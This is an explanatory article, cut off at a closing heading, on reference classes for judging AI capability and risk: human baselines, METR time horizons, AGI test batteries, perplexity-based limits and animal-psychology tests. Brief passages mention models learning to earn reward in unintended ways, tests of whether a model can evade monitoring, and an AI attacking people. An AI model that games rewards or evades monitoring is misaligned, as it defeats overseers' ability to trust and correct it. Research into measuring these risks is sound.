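# Humans, animals or all life: choosing a reference class for measuring advanced AI capability and risk

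## What a reference class is, and how it shapes the assessment of AI

A reference class is the set of things or events with which someone compares a case to score it or estimate a probability for it. Doctors compare a child's height with the heights of other children of the same age, and insurers compare a new driver with drivers they already insure. Anyone who wants to say how capable or dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is also needs a reference class. Most people who assess AI use humans. Others have proposed animals, all living things, or every agent that could possibly exist. The choice affects which facts are relevant. Someone who compares AI with humans might look at exam scores, while someone who compares it with all living things might look at whether it can stay alive without help.

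No feature of an AI system determines which reference class is right. Philosophers of probability have struggled with this problem since the nineteenth century, mostly using life expectancy as their example.

### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1876), in a passage that the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints. His example is the chance that John Smith, aged fifty, will live another eleven years. If eight in ten men of fifty do, Smith's chance as a member of that class is 80%. But he also has consumption (tuberculosis), comes from a northern climate, and is a man, a vertebrate and an animal, and each of these classes has its own death rate. Venn saw no logical ground for preferring one of them and called the choice "to a great extent arbitrary".

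Modern figures show how widely the answers can differ. Suppose the question is whether a 25-year-old American will reach 80, at the death rates of 2004. In the National Center for Health Statistics' *Revised United States life tables, 2000–2004* (2010), 97,809 of every 100,000 newborn boys are alive at 25 and 45,685 at 80, so a 25-year-old man has a 47% chance. For smoking, Jha, Ramasundarahettige and colleagues (2013), in *21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States*, followed about 200,000 adults and scaled their results to the national death rates of 2004, which makes them roughly comparable with the life tables.

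| Class | Chance of living from 25 to 80 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | National Center for Health Statistics |
| Women | 61% | National Center for Health Statistics |
| Men who never smoked | 61% | Jha and colleagues |
| Men who smoke | 26% | Jha and colleagues |
| Women who never smoked | 70% | Jha and colleagues |
| Women who smoke | 38% | Jha and colleagues |

A young woman who smokes has a 61% chance of reaching 80 if she is classed as a woman, and a 38% chance if she is classed as a woman who smokes. The first figure is higher than the average man's chance and the second is lower. Classed by smoking alone, she is about half as likely to reach 80 as someone who never smoked. All of these figures are correct, and they differ because they use different reference classes. The calendar year is also a choice of class, because a life table of this kind applies one year's death rates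 to an imaginary group for their whole lives. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which uses 2024 rates, gives a 53% chance of reaching 80 for men and 66% for women.

Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works fairly well for smokers, but it fails when each added detail shrinks the class towards a single member, or when there are good records for two overlapping classes but none for the people who belong to both.

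Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main theories of probability have versions of the reference class problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Many philosophers had seen it as a defect of one theory, frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) showed that statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once. The same tools cannot solve it for a prediction about one individual. People most want help with predicting the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, but these tools do not provide it because that arrival would be a single event.

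### A scale for capability and a base rate for risk

People who assess AI use reference classes for two jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

One use of a reference class is to set a scale. For example, "better than 90% of adults at arithmetic" ranks a system against adult humans. This statement describes capability, meaning what the system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. A class suits this purpose if its members can attempt the same tasks as the system and their results vary enough to form a scale.

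The other use of a reference class is to supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among the members of the class. For example, how often a new dominant species wiped out others is a base rate used to estimate risk, meaning the chance and size of harm. The members don't have to be tested, but the class needs past cases with known outcomes, and the causes of those outcomes should resemble the causes at work in the new case.

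Humans are a useful reference class for measuring an AI model's capability, but human base rates are a doubtful guide to its risk. Programmers can take the same programming test as the model under the same time limit, so their results can be meaningfully compared. Hardly any brilliant programmer has ever caused a mass catastrophe, but that is partly because programmers sleep, fear prison and cannot run as ten thousand copies. A model with the same skill may not share those limits.

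The class of newly dominant species has the opposite problem. It yields a frequency, because biologists can count the large animal species that disappeared after humans arrived on a continent. But it can't serve as a scale for capability, because humans and the animals they hunted never took the same test, and the number of species lost doesn't show whether a given model is closer in capability to the humans or to the animals.

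### The outside view and reference class tennis

When forecasters start from a base rate, they call it taking the outside view. The management scholar Dan Lovallo recalled in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in about 1993. The inside view is a forecast built from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, its steps and foreseeable obstacles. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to see their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

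The forecaster takes the average for the class and then adjusts it. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when the forecaster knows only her city. The best guess is the average for women there. If the forecaster then learns that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team, the forecaster guesses higher. Kahneman adds that the method shows roughly where the answer lies, provided the class is properly chosen.

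People disagree about which reference class to use for advanced AI. The best-known complaint about using the outside view here comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Yudkowsky accepts the evidence for the outside view in everyday planning. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the past record predicts far better than plans do in such cases because there are many of them, and the new one differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other.

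Nobody has such a barrel for AI that improves itself, and Yudkowsky shows what happens when people pick a reference class anyway. One commenter grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true, and concluded that nothing would happen. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the great accelerations of growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, that of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a new era with a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky's own candidates were the origin of life and the step from evolution to human design, which would suggest that any forecast of business as usual ends up looking absurdly timid. The three classes led to three different conclusions, and there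 was no agreed way to choose among them. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis" and preferred to drop the analogies and reason about causes, even if this produced only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson had already answered part of this objection. Yudkowsky had argued on a mailing list that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from one unchanging process, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't need to meet such a strict standard, and suggested a class: occasions on which somebody predicted an event and declared it unlike anything before. The reply is fair, since people have made such claims before, but it doesn't explain why that class is better than the others. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that forecasters need some idea of what counts as similar before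 they can pick a class, so they have to use judgement before they count any cases.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff offers a more practical defence in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which gathers several reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, including earlier inventions, defective products, known extinction threats and the rise of more intelligent species. Freitas-Groff finds the charge of "reference class tennis" informative but "not all that damning". Even when there are many classes, some are more plausible than others. The spread of their answers suggests a reasonable range, which for human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Comparing the classes also shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. In this collection, giving more weight to what humans have done to other animals should make a reader more worried about AI.

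The range is the weakest part of this defence, because whoever draws up the list of reference classes decides how many mild ones and how many alarming ones to include. I think tracing a number back to its class is the part worth keeping.

Someone who rates the danger from AI high because of the mammoths' extinction has to explain how AI programs running in a data centre resemble a band of human hunters. Evidence can bear on that comparison.

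### What goes into a measure

Besides a reference class, a measure needs a property to count, a unit, test conditions and a rule for turning observations into a result. In "better than 90% of adults at arithmetic", the class is adults, the property is correct answers and the unit is the percentile. The claim omits conditions that could change the result, such as whether the adults had a calculator, whether the AI system got one attempt or a hundred, and whether the adults were a cross-section of the public or students paid a small fee. A careful report states its human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI.

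Changing any one part of a comparison can reverse a ranking. An elephant lifts more kilograms than an ant but a smaller multiple of its own weight, so changing the unit reverses their ranking even though the class and the property stay the same.

People have proposed comparing AI with humans, animals, all life and every possible agent. Each class is wider than the last and its members have fewer abilities in common, so the property being measured has to change too. Most animals cannot sit the written exams that humans can, so a comparison with them has to use tasks that need no language, such as finding food or remembering where it was. Bacteria and oak trees share even less with an AI model, so a comparison with all life has to use something that every organism does. For every possible agent, including those nobody has built, theorists define success mathematically across a vast range of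 imaginary environments.

Biological comparisons bring in four properties that an exam leaves out:

- Survival is whether the system can keep going, and through what disturbances. For AI the hard version of the question includes the power stations and chip factories behind it. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems and industry that could carry on if all humans were gone.
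- Reproduction covers how fast copies appear, how much they vary and who decides which of them spread.
- Energy use can mean the power that a system draws or the work it gets out of each unit of energy, and a system may look large on one count and poor on the other.
- Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. Some definitions require that the goals be the system's own, and under those a very able program may have none.

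How capable a leading language model of late 2026 seems, when it runs in a data centre and works for hours at a time on software, depends on what it is compared with. Compared with humans, it is better than nearly all adults at programming and mathematics. Compared with animals, its abilities are uneven. No ape can follow its conversation, but without a robot body it cannot cross an unfamiliar cellar to find food, as any rat can. Compared with all life, it is dependent, because a bacterium feeds, repairs and copies itself unaided, while the model stops when people stop supplying electricity and spare parts. Its rank among all possible agents is unknown, because nobody can test it in every possible environment and the rank would depend on how much weight each environment received.

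## Humans as the measure: scores, percentiles and working time

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical adult, a well-educated adult, a skilled professional, the best expert in a field, every human being, or human civilisation working together. These levels differ greatly. A typical adult can't read a chest X-ray but a radiologist can, and no radiologist could build the X-ray machine alone. People who argue about whether AI has reached human level often have different humans in mind, as do people who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.

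### Which humans?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that also matches exceptional people, such as those who compose great symphonies or find new theories in physics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets a standard between these two, requiring an AI's mental abilities to be at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

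In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who do such work usually have training and experience, so in effect the charter compares AI with skilled professionals. It also limits the comparison to work that people are paid for, which includes tax advice but not bringing up one's own children.

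In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording could mean beating each person at that person's best subject, or beating everyone working together.

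Outperforming every individual human is very different from matching what humans can do together. Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone, because thousands of specialists each know a small part of the process and their firms depend on one another's machines and chemicals. An AI system could beat every chip engineer at that engineer's own job and still be unable to do what the industry does. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, uses an organisation as its unit of comparison and describes hypothetical AI systems that carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations.

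A company or a whole profession may be a fairer comparison for an AI system than a single person, because a language model is trained on the writing of millions of people and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Testers use individuals mostly because one person can take a test in an afternoon. Comparing AI with groups also matters for risk, because an AI system that attacked people would face their armies, police forces and software companies together, and might fail even if it were cleverer than any one defender.

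### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed grading AI on a task by the percentage of adults with the relevant skill that it outperforms. For English writing, the comparison group would be adults who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

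The scale also separates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the levels with their examples, which are now dated. Apple's voice assistant Siri was a Competent narrow system, and the chess computer Deep Blue was a Virtuoso one. ChatGPT was an Emerging general system, one level below Competent, which no general system had yet reached.

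Comparing a program only with "skilled" adults can greatly change its percentile. Fewer than one adult in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a program that writes it worse than nearly every Finn still writes it better than 99.9% of the world's adults. Limiting the class to people with the skill avoids this problem, but somebody then has to decide how much skill is enough to count. A chess program's percentile, for example, depends on whether the class includes everyone who knows the rules or only tournament players.

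A percentile also shows how a program ranks against people, but not how far apart their performances are. In a field where most professionals perform about equally well, a small improvement can move a program from the 50th percentile to the 99th. Where the best professionals are far ahead of the rest, the same rise in rank requires a much larger improvement. In the general column, a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks, but the paper doesn't list the tasks. A model could qualify if the list were mostly programming tasks, yet fail if most of the tasks required remembering clients from one month to the next.

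### A battery of mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as memory and fluid reasoning are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this scheme over the past three decades, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

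Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities and break each into narrower ones. They then give the AI model tests modelled on those that psychologists give to people. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. They have published scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
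| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with that profile would need constant care, yet the total of 57 looks like an average student's grade. Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a convention. If memory storage made up a fifth of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51.

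*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* changes how the scores are combined, so that a strength in one area makes up less for a weakness in another. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 30%, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence, is 18%. The paper averages over a range of such means, and GPT-5's score drops to about 24%. The better calculation depends on the use. A translation agency can buy the skills its translator lacks elsewhere, so the ordinary average, or even one score, may serve it well. A system that has to run a project alone for a year will fail at its weakest point, so a mean that gives low scores more influence suits it better.

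*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, rates the battery highly for stating its reference class exactly. It also notes that the definition doesn't state whether a model passes if it does something only when a person prompts it. A well-educated adult notices that the rent is due without being prompted. The models in the table are well behind those of late 2026, so their totals don't show what AI can do today, but these models still illustrate well how uneven a model's abilities can be on a human scale.

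### Working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time, which avoids having to decide which mental abilities matter. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need to complete tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The tasks are mostly in software and take people anywhere from seconds to hours.

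METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do each task and records how long they take. It then has the model try the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Long tasks usually defeat a model more often than short ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. One way to write the curve is

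p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds at 89% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has k = 1 and crosses 50% at two hours, so the model's horizon is two hours, even though none of the tasks took that long. For an employer who wanted 80% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of half an hour.

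*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, opens with the question of what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. It means that a skilled person would need about that long for the tasks. People often misread the number as the time the model spends working, but the model may finish the tasks in a few minutes.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The estimate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026)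 revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers. METR had itself listed many of the ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, a computer can score every task, and none involves working with other agents. METR's 2025 paper also supports the complaint about the sample. METR gave some of its own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model's one-hour horizon measured against the contractors would be 3 to 12 minutes against the maintainers.

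OpenAI's staff give its agents less tidy work. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded alone at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Those figures suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do on the job. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI estimated the human times and did not test the same models on the same tasks. But a tenfold gap is too large to ignore, and METR's 27-hour figure very likely does not mean that AI can replace an employee for three days. Both sets of figures still show fast improvement.

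Comparing people and AI agents by money instead of time gives yet another result. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent make the same amount of progress; the agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR warns that the human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

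### Choosing the people

All of these scores depend on which people are used for comparison. On the very hard multiple-choice science questions in *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have earned 25%. A model that scores 50% is therefore better at these questions than skilled people from other fields, but worse than experts.

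*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither careful enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Its checklist asks researchers to report, among other things, whom they recruited, how many, and what pay, instructions, tools and time each person had. These details can easily change a result. For example, people have more reason to check their answers if they earn a bonus for correct ones than if they earn a flat fee per task, which rewards hurrying. A sample of ten people can give a fair estimate of the average, but it is far too small to estimate the 99th percentile.

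*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. This reference class is sensible for questions about people in general, but it would be useless for judging whether a model can do an AI researcher's work, because hardly anyone in the sample could do any of it.

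*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and models choose experiments in AI research. Its human baseline is the best attempt on each of eight open-ended tasks from a group of 24 experts. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the score mostly reflects the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them rather than programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, so it needed less than half as much to get equally far. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

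How impressive TasteVal's result is depends on how many experts tried each task. On average, the best of n people drawn at random from a profession outranks n/(n + 1) of it. If all 24 experts tried every task, the winner would outrank an average of 96% of similar experts, but if only three tried each one, the figure would be 75%. The best attempt on each task is also harder to beat than any single expert's, because a different person can win each time and lucky guesses count. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model chooses experiments better than a typical specialist. It is weaker evidence about the world's most gifted researchers, who may not have been among the 24, and it covers only eight tasks.

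### When AI passes people

Once a model beats everyone in the comparison group, a percentile can't show further progress. Chess players solved this problem long ago by rating programs on their games against other programs. A ratio such as TasteVal's 2.3 can also keep rising after the model has passed the best person, as long as people can still do the task and provide a baseline.

Time horizons have no formal ceiling, but they become hard to measure when a model completes almost every task in the set. The 50% point then lies beyond the longest tasks, and few results constrain the fitted curve. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an estimate of 12 hours with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Fixing this requires longer tasks, which people must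 also do so that their working time can be measured. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 40 hours would take 4,000 hours of work, or $600,000 at $150 an hour, not counting anyone who gave up.

Longer tasks also tend to have no answer that a computer can check. METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two on which the models did poorly. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Comparison with people still works in such areas, but human judges may be unable to tell a brilliant idea from a bad one when the ideas come from a system that is better at the subject than they are.

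The problem now matters for policy. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The condition for passing the first limit would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can track what a model is doing. They suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to gauge intelligence, and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

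Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Developers usually quote the logarithm, which they also call pretraining loss because it falls during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

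OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using figures that companies normally keep secret. On OpenAI's own program code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token was 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models.

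Perplexity is calculated without measuring human performance, so it is a strange gauge for a limit "relative to people". Testing people at next-token prediction doesn't supply the comparison either. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models beat humans at the task, although those models were hopeless at most human jobs. A perplexity limit can keep AI from advancing past a chosen point, but we need other evidence to work out how far above humans that point is.

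Pachocki concedes that companies use different test texts, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that reasoning step by step before answering makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes as an example of the last weakness that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. However, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

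Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the idea of shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but finds it flawed as the basis for a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability index is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

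| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn reward in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, independent auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

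Kaplan's table comes close to showing that perplexity alone cannot set a limit, but Altman and Brockman wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that different companies' scores are comparable, and that Pachocki has named neither a first limit nor a date. Like perplexity, Anthropic's index lacks a comparison with people. It shows how far one model is ahead of another, but a limit on how far AI may exceed people would need to include people in the measurement.

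### What a human yardstick misses

Some useful skills cannot be measured on a human scale. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which no person can do by looking at the sequence. There are no skilled adults to compare it with, so a percentile would be meaningless. Theorists who want to rank such abilities have looked for universal measures that need no human comparison.

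Test scores also leave out how fast a system works and how many copies of it can run. A program that translates as well as the median translator stays at the 50th percentile whether its owner runs one copy or a million, but a million copies working through the night would transform the profession. Scores don't include the energy that each answer takes, either. Cotra and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have both proposed asking whether a system could keep going without people, which a test score doesn't measure.

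A deeper objection is that a test score does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a human. Psychologists found over a century ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor general intelligence, or g. This is why a person's score on an hour of puzzles helps predict how well they will do a job that involves no such puzzles. We can't assume the same of a language model's score. The model may have seen similar questions in training, and its abilities can be uneven in ways that human abilities aren't, as the table for GPT-5 showed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on human testing, which had already defined the term.

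Defenders of measuring AI against humans can answer that AI replaces human work, and that governments care about jobs, wages and security. An employer doesn't need to know whether a model has g if it can do the accounts. This is a good defence of measures that observe the work itself, such as METR's horizons or OpenAI's success rates. It is a much weaker defence of a battery of mental tests, whose value depends on how well the scores predict performance on other tasks. Even within one company's research, OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users, so success at one kind of work is a poor predictor of success at another.

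An average over human abilities can make a model seem less dangerous than it is, or more. A model that remembers nothing from one day to the next would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI, but could still be the best in the world at breaking into computers. Another model might pass every part of the test and be no better at this than a well-educated adult, and few such adults can break into a bank's computers.

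## Animals as the measure: tests borrowed from animal psychology

Tests written for people leave out most of what nearly everyone can do. A question that every candidate gets right doesn't help an examiner rank them, so exams don't test whether people can cross a crowded room or remember that a cup hidden behind a kettle is still there. Many animals can do such things. Animal psychologists have spent more than a century devising tests that need no words, and some AI researchers now use these tests on machines.

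In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that making a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult was much easier than giving it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. In 2019 Crosby, Beyret and Halina announced an AI competition based on animal experiments, writing that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that it was "now time to tackle the easy ones".

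In 2023 Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare an artificial animal with the living one. In the original test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine succeeds if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. In the embodied version, researchers might ask whether an artificial beaver can build a dam, or whether an artificial squirrel can jump from tree to tree. The group proposed it more as a goal for research than as a finished test. Its difficulty depends heavily on the species, since a worm's movements are much easier to copy than a squirrel's.

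### A laboratory inside a computer

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the Animal-AI Environment, the simulated laboratory used in the 2019 competition. A program controls a ball-shaped character in a fenced arena. It receives a picture of what is in front of the character and can move the character forwards or backwards or turn it. Green and yellow spheres are food, while red spheres and red patches of floor end the test in failure. The score also falls steadily, which puts pressure on the program to act quickly, as hunger does on an animal. In a test of t steps, the program loses 1/t points per step, so if the only food is worth one point and the program reaches it halfway through, it finishes with half a point. Each test has a pass mark.

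Researchers build the tests from walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks, mostly copying animal experiments. In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier, so the program must first move away from the food to reach it. In tests of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, the food rolls behind a wall. In tests of causal reasoning, the program must use a tool, such as a U-shaped block that can pull food off a deadly patch of floor.

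The 900 tests consist of 300 tasks with three variants each. Sixty teams had four months to train their programs. The teams knew which objects could appear, but the organisers kept the tests secret and told them only how many their programs had passed. Secrecy mattered because a program, like an animal, can repeat a practised sequence of moves without understanding the problem. The organisers also tested a baseline of a few hand-written rules that steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger.

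| Task | What it requires | Baseline: tests passed | Best entry: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-maze | Choosing the better of two visible rewards | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| Detour | Moving away from food in order to reach it | 0% | 31.1% |
| Radial maze | Collecting food from several arms | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| Spatial elimination | Working out where food must be from where it is not | 0% | 25.9% |
| Delayed gratification | Waiting for a larger reward | 32.1% | 50.0% |
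| Support and gravity | Finding food that falls or rests on something | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | Following food that goes out of sight | 0% | 25.6% |
| Numerosity | Choosing the larger number of rewards | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | Moving objects to get at food | 0.8% | 9.5% |

Chicks a few days old can keep track of hidden objects, but no entry passed more than about a quarter of the tests of this ability. The hand-written rules passed nearly three-quarters of the Y-maze tests without learning, so the high score on those tests is less impressive than it looks.

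*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's programs on 40 of the tests. The children had twice as long, to allow for their slower reactions. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing between visible rewards, but the children were much better at detours and hidden objects. Both did badly with tools, though at least six children passed each test.

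Later programs did not pass all the tests either. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023; published in *Behavior Research Methods* in 2025) describes two learning programs that practised on one variant of every task before taking all 900 tests. Dreamer-v3, which had done very well in the video game Minecraft, would have come 25th of 64 in the original competition. PPO, a standard learning method, would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. The competition's winner also used a form of PPO, but with nearly three times as much practice and a training course its designer built by hand. The ranking therefore depends on training as well as method.

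### How a test can mislead

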